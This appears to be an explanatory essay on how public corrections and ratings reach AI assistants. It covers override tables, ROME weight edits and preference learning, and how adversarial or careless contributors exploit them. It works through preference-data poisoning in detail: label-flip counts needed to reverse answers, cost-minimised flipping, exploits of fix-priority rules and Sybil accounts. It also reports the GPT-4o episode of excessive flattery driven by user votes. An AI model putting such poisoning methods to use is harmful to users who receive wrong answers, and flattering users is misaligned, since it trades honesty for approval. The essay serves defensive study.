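# Adversarial and careless contributors when the public can correct an AI system

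## How a public correction becomes a rule or a reward

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Developers cannot test everything people will ask, so users are the first to find many of the assistants' mistakes. Developers therefore let people outside the company report or rate what a system does, and occasionally change it. A corrector is anyone who submits a change or judgement meant to fix an AI system's behaviour.

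Suppose a nurse asks an assistant about drug X, sees that the answer gives the wrong dose, and submits a correction. The developer can accept her correction as a binding fix, which the system must then follow wherever it applies. Or the developer can treat it as rating feedback, pooling it with other votes, thumbs and comparisons to use as a reward signal in training. A binding fix preserves the dose she submitted, whereas a rating records only approval or disapproval and can be outweighed by other ratings in the pool.

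### The correction as a binding fix

The simplest binding fix is an entry in an override table, a list of questions with answers that replace whatever the model would have produced. If the software requires an exact match, an entry for "What is the adult dose of drug X?" has little effect, good or bad, because a user who types "how much X can I take" still gets the old answer. Developers can loosen the match with a pattern rule that looks for certain words, but *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) describes such rules as brittle. It proposes patches in plain English of the form "if c, then q", with one step to judge whether c holds and another to apply q. In its tests, one to seven patches did at least as well as up to 100 training examples. Such patches save developers work, but they also give whoever writes them a lot of influence over the model's answers.

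The condition matters as much as the answer because it determines the correction's scope, which is the set of inputs on which the correction changes the system's behaviour, intended or not. For example, if a patch gives the right dose for adults but leaves out the word "adult", the system will also apply that dose to infants, for whom it is wrong.

A developer can also store corrections and retrieve them when a similar question arrives. *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022) describes an early design, a table that pairs questions with users' feedback. The system adds to the table whenever a user gives new feedback, and it checks each later question against the stored ones. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, built a more elaborate version, SERAC, which leaves the original model unchanged. For each new question,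 a small classifier estimates the probability that the question falls within the scope of each stored correction. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second model answers from the question and that correction. Otherwise the original model answers.

This procedure does not test whether a stored correction is true. After Mitchell's group gave a small chatbot the entry "Topic: vaccines. Sentiment: positive", it went from calling vaccines bad to praising them. A negative entry about bananas just as readily switched a chatbot's responses about them from positive to negative.

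*COUNTERMEM* (2026) adds such a check. The system saves a correction only after an evaluator has confirmed that it improved the result, and it also saves the conditions for using the correction. In one example, a database query for people aged "at least 18" wrongly uses "greater than 18". The stored correction includes the boundary value in later "at least" queries, but a query for ages strictly above 18 should keep the original comparison. The check works because a computer can run a query and inspect the result. A medicine dose can't be tested as quickly, so somebody has to consult a reliable source.

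Editing the model itself is more invasive. A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced a method, ROME, for changing a single fact in them. ROME first traces which middle layers of the network matter for retrieving the fact. It then alters one weight matrix W in one of those layers by adding the product of two vectors:

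$$W' = W + u\,v^{T}$$

Mathematicians call an addition of this form a rank-one update. It edits one fact at a time, in one direction only, so an edit that attaches a new dose to drug X would not by itself change the answer to "which drug has this dose?". The edited model may also generate further facts that are plausible but have no basis. A reviewer cannot read the change as they could read a line in a table, although *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form can help reveal which layer somebody has edited.

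The last two forms are cruder and easier to apply. A developer can state the right dose of drug X in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Or the developer can install a filter, a separate program that inspects questions or draft answers and blocks some of them. A filter that blocks the wrong dose for drug X may also block a correct answer about another medicine that has that dose. The advantage of the system prompt is speed. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then on Monday began a full return to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

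### The correction as a rating

On the other route, the nurse presses a thumbs-down button, or the assistant shows her two answers and she picks the one with the right dose. Training a model on judgements of this sort goes by the name of preference learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual sequence. The developer collects many comparisons between pairs of answers and assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, r(x, y). If the two answers in a pair have the scores r₁ and r₂, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability P that a person prefers the first to the second:

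$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

How often one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88% of the time.

Nobody can observe the scores directly, so the developer trains a reward model, a second network that assigns a number to any answer. The developer chooses this network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then adjusts the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, where the reward model is still accurate.

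The nurse's choice therefore shifts the reward model a little, and the reward model in turn shifts the assistant. Much of her meaning can be lost in the process. She preferred one answer because its dose was right, but that answer may also have been shorter or more cautious than the other, and her vote does not record which difference mattered. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of binary votes in general in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*.

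Two newer methods shorten the chain. Rafailov's group proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training simpler and more stable. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled "good" or "bad" instead of pairs. A thumbs-down is such a label, so KTO suits the data that ordinary users produce. In the paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat methods that need comparisons, on models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Researchers have since used it to train for factual accuracy, as in *MR-Align* (2025).

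Developers train on those data. The flattering GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, and that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. This did not require anyone to attack the system. OpenAI chooses how much weight each reward signal gets, however, so it can reduce the influence of the votes as a whole. How much influence a single vote has among the others is a mathematical question.

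### Who submits, and what they control

An adversarial corrector wants the system to behave worse, or to serve the corrector's own ends. For drug X, this could be a rival manufacturer who wants the medicine to look dangerous, or someone who wants patients harmed. A careless corrector has no bad intent but submits a correction that is wrong, hasty, too broad, or machine-written and unchecked. The nurse might remember the children's dose and report it as the adult one, or paste in a figure from another chatbot.

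An adversarial contributor and a careless one can submit the same words, so a reviewer who sees only the words cannot tell them apart. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) raises a similar difficulty with reports of bias in AI models, because a report may itself be biased and outsiders may be unable to establish whether it is legitimate. Intent matters more once a defence is in place, because an adversary can watch which submissions get through and change the next one, while a careless person has no reason to. Many careless people can still make the same mistake at once if they rely on the same wrong source.

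People who submit a written correction control its wording and often its claimed scope. For example, a statement that is true of tablets but not injections becomes false if the submitter leaves out the word "tablet", because it then covers both. Raters have less control, since a vote has no wording, but they do choose the question that produces the answer. Both may control how many accounts they use. In a Sybil attack, one person uses many accounts that look independent, so that one opinion looks like a consensus. OpenAI evidently takes this kind of manipulation seriously. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March to reward outsiders for finding safety problems, covers ways of bypassing controls on automation and manipulating account trust signals.

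Submitters also choose when to submit. An adversary can submit a false dose when few reviewers are working, or hold back a batch of votes until shortly before the developer collects training data.

These powers can lead to three kinds of harm. First, a false correction can get in, so that the assistant tells everyone who asks about drug X to take the wrong dose. Second, the assistant can stop giving correct answers. If a group votes down accurate answers about the drug, or persuades the developer to filter them, patients may get a refusal or a vague reply instead of the correct figure. Third, unrelated behaviour can get worse. A rule about drug X might change the answers about a medicine with a similar name, or votes against one dose might teach the model to avoid giving doses at all.

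A true correction can cause this last kind of damage. Mitchell and colleagues tested for it with "hard out-of-scope inputs", questions that closely resemble the corrected one but should keep their old answers. For example, correcting the USS Lawrence's ship type should not change the system's answer about the USS Sumner. Somebody therefore has to check both whether a submission is true and which other answers it changes.

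### How open present systems are

Most products let the public comment, but the company decides what to change. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback tool. The other 32 typically offered a vote, most commonly thumbs up or down, and often a list of preset categories or a comment box. The sample covers free services in English, and the study's screenshots date from March 2025, so details may have changed. With tools like these, the nurse could mark the answer as inaccurate and type in the right dose, but none of the tools in the study would put that dose into the next user's answer. Some interviewees doubted that product teams would read their comments. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) similarly argues that the public has important things to report about its experience of AI in general, but decision makers typically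 do not listen.

Flaw reporting is a more formal version of the same arrangement. It borrows from computer security, where researchers report a weakness privately and give the vendor time to repair it before they publish. Cattell and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI, with an adjudication process to decide which reports are valid. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Validity is hard to judge because everyone expects a learned model to make some mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one misclassified email, but some errors are unacceptable even once, presumably including a dangerous dose. A vendor may accept an invalid report, or reject a valid one on statistical grounds that nobody outside can verify.

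Researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions have proposed a standard report form, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, and a central clearinghouse for known flaws. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people who found flaws at the time either emailed the developer and heard nothing back or shamed the company on social media. OpenAI's bounty scheme is more orderly but selective. Some attacks on AI agents qualify only if they work at least half the time, and OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. The company's own teams sort the submissions, so a malicious report can waste their time or mislead them but cannot change the product unless they act on it.

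That barrier is missing where public input takes effect without a decision by the developer's staff. This caused trouble for Microsoft's Bing Translator when users' suggestions displaced its own translations. The nearest current case is Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and decides whether to accept suggested edits. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that registered users could submit these suggestions. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, cite a median wait of roughly three minutes for a decision in the first few months. In their own sample, the system approved or implemented 76.5% of factual edits before it stopped processing them in late April 2026.

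The public's part in this is smaller than it first appears. Thirteen people submitted 42.6% of the human requests in the sample, and CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) found that Grok had become the main source of suggestions as well as the judge of them. According to Adair's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), the site resumed updating in late September, and it shows readers' requests and whether Grok approved them. An accepted edit changes an article but does not constrain Grok's behaviour elsewhere.

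As of December 2026, no major assistant is known to let anonymous users make binding corrections that apply to other people. ChatGPT's memory feature can carry a correction into later conversations, but only for the user who made it. A correction can still reach other people indirectly, through AI systems that cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis from March 2026 that counted about 356,000 Grokipedia citations in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. If somebody persuaded Grok to accept a false dose for drug X, the figure could appear in another company's assistant even though that company had never accepted a correction.

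## Theory: how far one submission can move the system

How much a single submission matters depends on how the developer combines it with the others. Suppose ten nurses enter the adult dose of drug X. Nine enter 10 mg and the tenth enters 1,000 mg, maliciously or by mistake. The mean is then 109 mg, but the median, the middle value when the figures are sorted, is still 10 mg.

Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad contributions that can push the combined result to any value. The mean's breakdown point is practically zero, because one person who can enter any number can move the mean anywhere. The median's is one half, because the median stays within the range of the honest figures as long as most figures are honest.

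A thumbs-up is safer than a typed number because the contributor can't choose how large it is. An attacker who uses ratings therefore needs many votes.

### Outvoting the honest raters

Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers about drug X and 700 of them choose the one with the right dose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds:

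$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{700}{300} \approx 0.85$$

If attackers cast 100 votes for the wrong dose, the difference falls to ln(700/400), or 0.56. It takes 400 such votes to reach a tie and 401 to reverse the order. An attacker who can change existing votes, for example by taking over accounts, needs to change only 201 to reverse the order, because each change removes a vote from one side and adds it to the other.

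Random error does less harm. If 100 careless people press either button with equal probability, the difference falls only to about 0.76. But 100 careless people who all trust the same misprinted leaflet have the same effect as 100 hostile people.

A lower score does not translate directly into worse answers, because training still has to turn scores into behaviour. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the standard formula for the assistant that results if training fully succeeds. When the starting model gives both answers equally often, it reduces to

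$$\frac{P(\text{right dose})}{P(\text{wrong dose})} = e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\tau}$$

where τ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. They used τ = 0.1 in their own experiments, and with that value the drug X votes work out as follows.

| Hostile votes added | Score difference | Share of votes for the right dose | Assistant's chance of giving the right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
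| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% |
| 100 | 0.56 | 64% | 99.6% |
| 300 | 0.15 | 54% | 82% |
| 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | −0.13 | 47% | 21% |

The first 100 hostile votes barely change what patients read, but the 200 votes on either side of the tie change it drastically. The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the vote counts exactly. A real one won't, so the real drop is probably less regular.

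### Rare topics

Drug X is protected in this example because 1,000 people voted on it. A rare medicine may have only three honest votes, all for the right dose. By the same formula, four hostile votes would then be enough to make the assistant give the right dose only about 5% of the time. In practice, the reward model also learns from votes on other medicines, which might limit the damage, or spread it if those votes are hostile too.

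The median does not solve this problem. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) notes that when there are far more items than people can score, some items will have no honest scores, so a single malicious voter can set the result. The paper proposes guaranteeing instead that removing any one voter changes any item's score by less than a chosen amount L, so F malicious voters can shift a score by at most F times L.

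One of their methods achieves this by adding a term to the usual definition of the median. If the voters' scores for an item are θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the result is the number z that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each voter can pull against it only with a fixed force. With L = 1, a lone voter who gives a score of 1,000 moves the result to 1. Three honest voters who each give 10 move it to 3. If four attackers then each give −10, the result is −1, whereas the ordinary median would be −10.

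The cap also applies to honest people, so three nurses who know the right dose of a rare medicine can barely move the system toward it. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with this kind of cap can always recover what a majority of sufficiently active voters agree on. Because the cap applies per voter, someone with 50 accounts is allowed 50 times as much influence.

### An edit that ignores the honest majority

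A binding fix works differently, and ROME, the method for editing a single fact in a model's weights, shows the difference exactly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* treats a weight matrix W inside the network as a store of pairs. Each pair has a key k, a vector that represents the subject, and a value v, a vector from which later layers work out the answer. Let K hold all the existing keys and V their values. To insert a new pair (k\*, v\*), ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that solves

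$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The expression on the left measures the disturbance to stored associations, and ROME makes it as small as possible. The condition on the right is not negotiable. The problem has a closed-form solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{T}$$

Multiplying both sides by k\* reduces the fraction to v\* − Wk\*, so Ŵk\* = v\* for any invertible C. Existing knowledge enters the formula only through C, which ROME estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text, and C affects only how the change spreads to other keys. If the network had seen a thousand times as much honest text of the same kind, C would be a thousand times larger, but the factor would cancel and the edit would be identical.

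For example, let W be the row (10, 20), let drug X have the key (1, 0) and let drug Y have the key (0, 1), so that the stored doses are 10 mg and 20 mg. Suppose the training text repeated the dose of drug X a million times, and an attacker then gets one edit accepted, with the key (1, 0) and the value 100. The formula gives the new row (100, 20), the same result as if the text had mentioned drug X only once. A third drug with the key (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the other two, goes from 15 mg to 60 mg although nobody edited it. Experiments are needed to measure how often real edits have such side effects.

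If the developer averaged the attacker's figure with the million honest ones, the dose would become 10.00009 mg. Some model editing methods do something close to this averaging. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, pursue the same objective, except that MEMIT replaces ROME's strict condition with a penalty for missing the target. The formulas in *MetaKE* (2026) imply that an edit with such a penalty achieves only a fraction of the planned change, s/(1 + s), where s shrinks as the stored data gain weight. The edit achieves 90% of the change when s is 9, and about 1% when s is 0.01.

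In principle, a developer could choose the weights so that honest data limits the effect of a bad edit, but in practice developers choose them so that edits succeed. When Gupta's group edited single facts in three models, the new fact became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases with ROME and in 99.6% to 100% with MEMIT. This reliability is useful to both honest correctors and attackers.

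However, the condition holds exactly only for the key k\*, which ROME computes by averaging over 50 short random texts placed before the subject's name. A real question produces a slightly different key, so the model's answer may differ from the edited one.

### When accepted fixes conflict

Conflicting edits cause trouble when they are imposed as strict conditions rather than counted as votes. If one accepted edit requires the key of drug X to give 10 and another requires 100, no matrix satisfies both. Gupta and colleagues extended ROME to insert many facts at once, but their formula works only if the new keys are independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. They suggest checking the keys for independence first and removing the facts that violate it from the batch.

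Nearly identical keys can be worse than identical ones. In the small example, the first edit sets the value to 10. If a second edit sets it to 100 under the key (1, 0.01), perhaps because of an alternative spelling of drug X, a solution now exists, the row (10, 9000), but it raises the dose of drug Y from 20 mg to 9,000 mg. Gupta's group found that batches often came close to this kind of instability. They fixed it by adding a small constant to the calculation, so that the edits no longer have to be matched exactly. When the two edits contradict each other under the same key, the adjusted formula gives a dose near the midpoint, 55 mg, which nobody submitted.

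Most systems would need a priority rule instead, and each rule creates an opening:

- If the latest fix wins, as happens when a developer applies ROME edits one after another, the attacker submits last.
- If the earliest fix wins, a false correction blocks the true one that follows.
- If the most specific fix wins, the attacker adds a harmless-looking condition, such as "for adults aged 18 to 90", and overrides the general rule for nearly everyone it covers.
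- If the fix that best matches the question wins, as in the SERAC system, the attacker copies the wording that patients use most.

A developer could also hold both fixes until a person chooses between them. This is the safest choice when the fixes concern a medicine, but it lets anyone suspend a correct fix by submitting one that contradicts it.

### What it costs to get a fix accepted

The strict condition applies only to accepted fixes, so a developer's main protection is the procedure for accepting them. If a fix takes effect once five people approve it, an attacker needs five accounts however large the honest public is. On the rating route, where 70% of honest raters choose the right dose, the attacker needs 5 votes against 10 honest ones, 401 against 1,000 and 400,001 against a million. A larger honest public therefore makes ratings safer, but it makes a fixed threshold safer only if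 the extra people review fixes and can vote them down.

The developer could instead require approval from a fixed share of all users. That would stop the attacker, but it would also stop nearly every honest correction, because few people know or care about the dose of a rare medicine.

Assigning reviewers at random is a better compromise. If 10% of reviewers are hostile and the developer draws five for each fix, hostile reviewers hold a majority about 0.9% of the time. The attacker can no longer choose who decides, and new honest reviewers lower the hostile share. But an attacker who can resubmit without limit would succeed after about 117 attempts on average, so the number of attempts matters as much as the number of reviewers.

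### Theorems on corrupted preferences

The 401-vote calculation treats each topic separately. A real reward model scores every answer using the same features (numbers that summarise the text), so an attacker can choose which of many thousands of comparisons to corrupt. Several recent papers calculate how much this choice helps the attacker.

Kusaka's group studied an annotator who cannot change the answers but can flip the labels that mark which one is better. When the reward model's features are fixed, training depends on the labels only through certain sums, one for each feature. Many different patterns of flips give the same sums and therefore the same reward model, so the attacker can look for the pattern with the fewest flips. Finding it is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably. This reduces the number of flips most when there are many more comparisons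 than features.

They tested this on an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers. Their method reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30% on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and by 8% to 13% on one of 73,907, but did not reduce it on one of 3,820. On the largest dataset, the attack with fewer flips was also weaker. For one model, the increase in length fell from 55% to 27%. The theory assumes that the attacker knows the labels and the form of the reward model, and that labels can change by fractions, as if many people had rated each pair.

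Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a limit from the other direction. They study DPO with a simplified, "log-linear" model, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each question. Training stops where the pulls of all the comparisons, together with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, balance. Flipping one label changes the total pull by a fixed vector, whatever state the model is in. To make training stop at a model of the attacker's choosing, the flips must together cancel the pull that the honest data would exert there. If g is that pull and β a training setting, the attacker needs at least

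$$\frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}$$

flips. The drug X votes show why. At a tie, each of the 700 votes for the right dose pulls half a unit one way and each of the 300 others pulls half a unit back, leaving a net pull of 200. Each flip removes one unit, so 200 flips produce the tie. More honest comparisons of the same kind increase g, and the number of flips has to rise with it.

The same paper gives conditions under which no attack with K flips can succeed, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. A developer could use them to certify safety against such attacks, though only for this simplified model and a particular target. Finding the smallest attack is computationally hard in general, but this is weak protection. Yang and colleagues planted a successful attack of seven flips in a test with 50 real comparisons, and a greedy method found all seven in about 0.14 milliseconds.

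An attacker may prefer to add new comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case for an attacker who knows everything about the system and can write an answer pair with any desired difference in features. Yang's group summarises the result as showing that even this attacker must add pairs in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Nika and colleagues also find that DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model than training through a separate reward model does, and that this tendency is stronger when the attacker's target is further from the starting model.

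Developers can also limit the damage during training. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the defender calculates the potential effect of flipping each comparison's label and deletes the K comparisons with the largest effects. A softer version gives them less weight. The defender does not need to know which labels are false, because the potential effect is the same whether a label is true or flipped.

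In a severe test, the three researchers flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels, or 30%. When they flipped the labels on the most influential comparisons, deletion reduced the gap between the trained model and an unattacked one from 0.155 to 0.018, on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The benefit was much smaller against a targeted attack, where deletion did only 9.3% better than a simple penalty for moving away from the starting model.

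The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, which the developer has to guess. Guessing too high discards honest votes, and losing them can do more harm than the attack. This could be a problem for rare topics, where a deleted comparison may be the only one.

Some decision problems resist corruption with no special defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, while an attacker watches and alters the rewards. It covers only linear problems, in which rewards are weighted sums of known features, and gives a test for whether the attacker can steer the learner with little tampering. Suppose, for example, that the features of the attacker's preferred action are exactly the average of those of two other actions. Its reward is then always the average of theirs,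 so it can never beat both. In resistant problems, the tampering needed to steer the learner grows in proportion to the length of training.

In vulnerable problems, the total tampering an attack requires grows more slowly. The attacker leaves the preferred action alone and makes the alternatives look worse, which requires tampering only when the learner tries an alternative, and that happens less and less often. So more honest data does not always make an attack harder when somebody can tamper with rewards throughout training. However, this attacker has far more power than a person with a thumbs-down button, and the linear description only approximates real systems.

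Raters can also distort the result without wanting to sabotage anything. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study whether a training method can make honesty each rater's best policy. In one of their examples, two raters judge two answers on two qualities, which we can think of as brevity and caution. Answer A scores ½ on each quality, and answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on caution. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about caution. If both are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against ¾. If the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes brevity, her votes cancel the second rater's votes for caution, and B wins. The winning answer is then worth ¾ to her instead of ½, and its value to the second rater falls from ½ to 0.

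Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that adds up everyone's estimated preferences. They also prove that with k raters, any method that fully protects against this by always rewarding honesty can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction.

Their compromise takes the median of the raters' estimated preferences, one feature at a time, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. The gain from lying then shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons, and if the number of raters also grows, the result approaches the best possible one. This requires assuming that the system can adjust every feature independently, which seems optimistic for written answers, since a more cautious answer is often a longer one. The method also needs many comparisons from each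 rater, but most members of the public press a button once and leave.

### From movement to damage

How far a submission moves the system is only part of the harm it does. A rough estimate of the whole is

$$\text{damage} = \text{scope} \times \text{change} \times \text{severity} \times \text{duration}$$

Scope here is the number of affected questions per day, change is the increase in the probability of a wrong answer, severity is the average harm per wrong answer, and duration is the number of days before someone repairs the fault. Multiplying averages can mislead. For example, if a wrong dose is harmless to most adults but dangerous to infants, analysts should estimate the harm to each group separately and add the results.

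In an invented example, users ask 2,000 questions a day about drug X, and every 100 wrong answers cause one injury. A false binding fix makes every answer wrong. If the developer removes it after three days, the damage is 2,000 × 1 × 0.01 × 3, or 60 injuries.

Suppose the attacker adds 100 hostile votes to the pool of 1,000, and the developer does not retrain the assistant for 90 days. The probability of a wrong answer rises by about 0.0035, which causes about 6 injuries (2,000 × 0.0035 × 0.01 × 90). The binding fix causes that many in under eight hours. With 500 hostile votes, the probability rises by 0.79, which causes more than 1,400 injuries.

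The long duration is a reasonable assumption for votes, because nobody can delete a vote from a trained model as they would delete a line from a table. A false edit to the weights is easier to remove than a vote but harder than a line in a table. An investigator first has to find it, although the methods in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* can help identify what kind of fact somebody changed. Scope can matter more than duration. If the attacker words the binding fix to cover 40 equally popular medicines instead of one, it causes 2,400 injuries in the same three days.

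## Theory: what reputation can and cannot do when contributors are anonymous

Overturning a 700-to-300 result on drug X takes 401 hostile votes. If accounts are free, one person with a short program can open enough of them to cast every vote. A developer who cannot see who is behind an account can still give it a reputation, which is a score based on its record, such as who trusts it and how often it has been right.

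### Counting accounts instead of people

Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pass as several, except under unrealistic assumptions. In his model, strangers can show they are separate only by doing something one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ten people. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each and create any number of fake identities.

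Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem. If a site admits anyone whom three members vouch for, three hostile members can admit as many fake accounts as they like. Douceur also shows that if honest members don't coordinate their tests, a lone attacker can present a different identity to each group of three. With 3,000 honest members, the attacker can get 1,000 accounts accepted this way.

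The company behind an AI assistant is a central authority, so it can require something scarce from contributors, such as a phone number or a payment card. Its protection then depends on whoever issues the numbers or cards. If phone companies begin to sell cheap virtual numbers, the check weakens even though the AI company has changed nothing.

### Trust that starts from chosen accounts

A developer could also rank accounts by who trusts whom, much as PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, uses the links between pages. Such a method is symmetric if an account's score depends only on the pattern of trust around it, not on which account it is.

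Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful symmetric method is Sybil-proof, meaning that somebody can always improve their rank by adding fake accounts. Suppose a nurse ranks above an attacker. The attacker creates one fake account for every account in the network and copies all the trust links between them. The nurse's double has the same position in the copy as the nurse has in the original, so a symmetric method must give both the same score. The attacker owns the double and so now has an account that ranks equal to the nurse's.

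According to Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one account. In PageRank, for example, a page can often triple or quadruple its score by exchanging links with a single partner page, as Hopcroft and Sheldon explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (2008). They also point out that Cheng and Friedman's standard is very strict because it counts any gain in rank as a failure. A developer might accept a small gain.

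The developer can get around the theorem by giving up symmetry. It picks some starting accounts, for example 50 pharmacists whose identities it has checked, and lets trust flow outward from them. An attacker then gains nothing by copying the network, because no trust flows from the pharmacists into the copy. In the max-flow method, each trust link has a fixed capacity, and an account's score is the largest amount of trust that can flow to it from the starting accounts. A fake account that only the attacker trusts cannot score higher than the attacker.

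However, 100 fake accounts can each have the attacker's full score, as *MeritRank* (2022) notes. If the developer adds up votes weighted by these scores, the attacker's influence grows a hundredfold. The developer can prevent this by calculating a single flow to all the voters together, because the connections into the attacker's group have the same total capacity however many accounts the group contains.

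Sources disagree about whether max-flow also protects rankings. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) says that it does, but Loiseau's slides say that it does not. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the starting accounts send 1 unit of trust to the attacker and 0.5 to a rival, and the attacker passes 1 unit on to the rival, giving the rival 1.5 in total. If the attacker withdraws that trust, the rival falls to 0.5 and the attacker moves ahead with its own score still at 1. Loiseau lists another method, PathRank, as safe on both counts. It scores accounts by their shortest path from the starting accounts, so an attacker can only affect accounts that are already further away.

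When reputation starts from chosen accounts, newcomers and outsiders have little say. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) studies currencies whose members certify one another and where each new member must be close enough to a set share of well-connected members. A group too far from those members cannot introduce any accounts, fake or real, and the rule slows the network's growth. Similarly, a nurse whom none of the pharmacists' contacts know would have no influence, even if she knew more than they did about a medicine sold only in her country.

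*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to rate online providers in a market where AI agents buy their services. The method passes trust along past payments, starting from the providers a buyer already uses. In simulated attacks on the ratings shown to 813 buyers, the attacker had to spend the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% under a standard method that counts shared customers. Providers with no connection to the buyer stayed unrated. The method resists manipulation because an attacker has to pay honest providers to gain trust. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is free, so a system built on votes would need some other link that is hard to fake.

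### Weighting people by their record

A developer can also judge contributors by how often they are right. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to do this when nobody knows the correct answers, as when several doctors assess the same patient and disagree. The method can start from the majority answer to each question. It estimates each person's error rates against those answers, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to people who made fewer errors. It repeats both steps until the results settle.

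For a question with two possible answers, the best weight has a simple form. If a person is right with probability p, their answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p). Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each person gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A contributor who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and five of them together have 2.03, slightly less than the one good contributor. If all five disagree with the good contributor about drug X, the good contributor is right about 54% of the time.

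Weighting contributors by their accuracy works well against carelessness. Somebody who answers at random is right half the time and gets a weight of zero, while somebody who is nearly always wrong gets a negative weight, so the system counts their answers as evidence for the opposite. Dawid and Skene's method also records which mistakes each person makes, so it can allow for a nurse who regularly confuses two particular answers.

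The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently, so a shared wrong source, such as the misprinted leaflet, can still lead to a wrong result. A hostile majority is a deeper problem because the votes alone cannot show which group is telling the truth. In the two-answer case, reversing every answer assumed to be correct and replacing every p with 1 − p fits the votes exactly as well. A method that starts from the majority will probably accept the attackers' answers.

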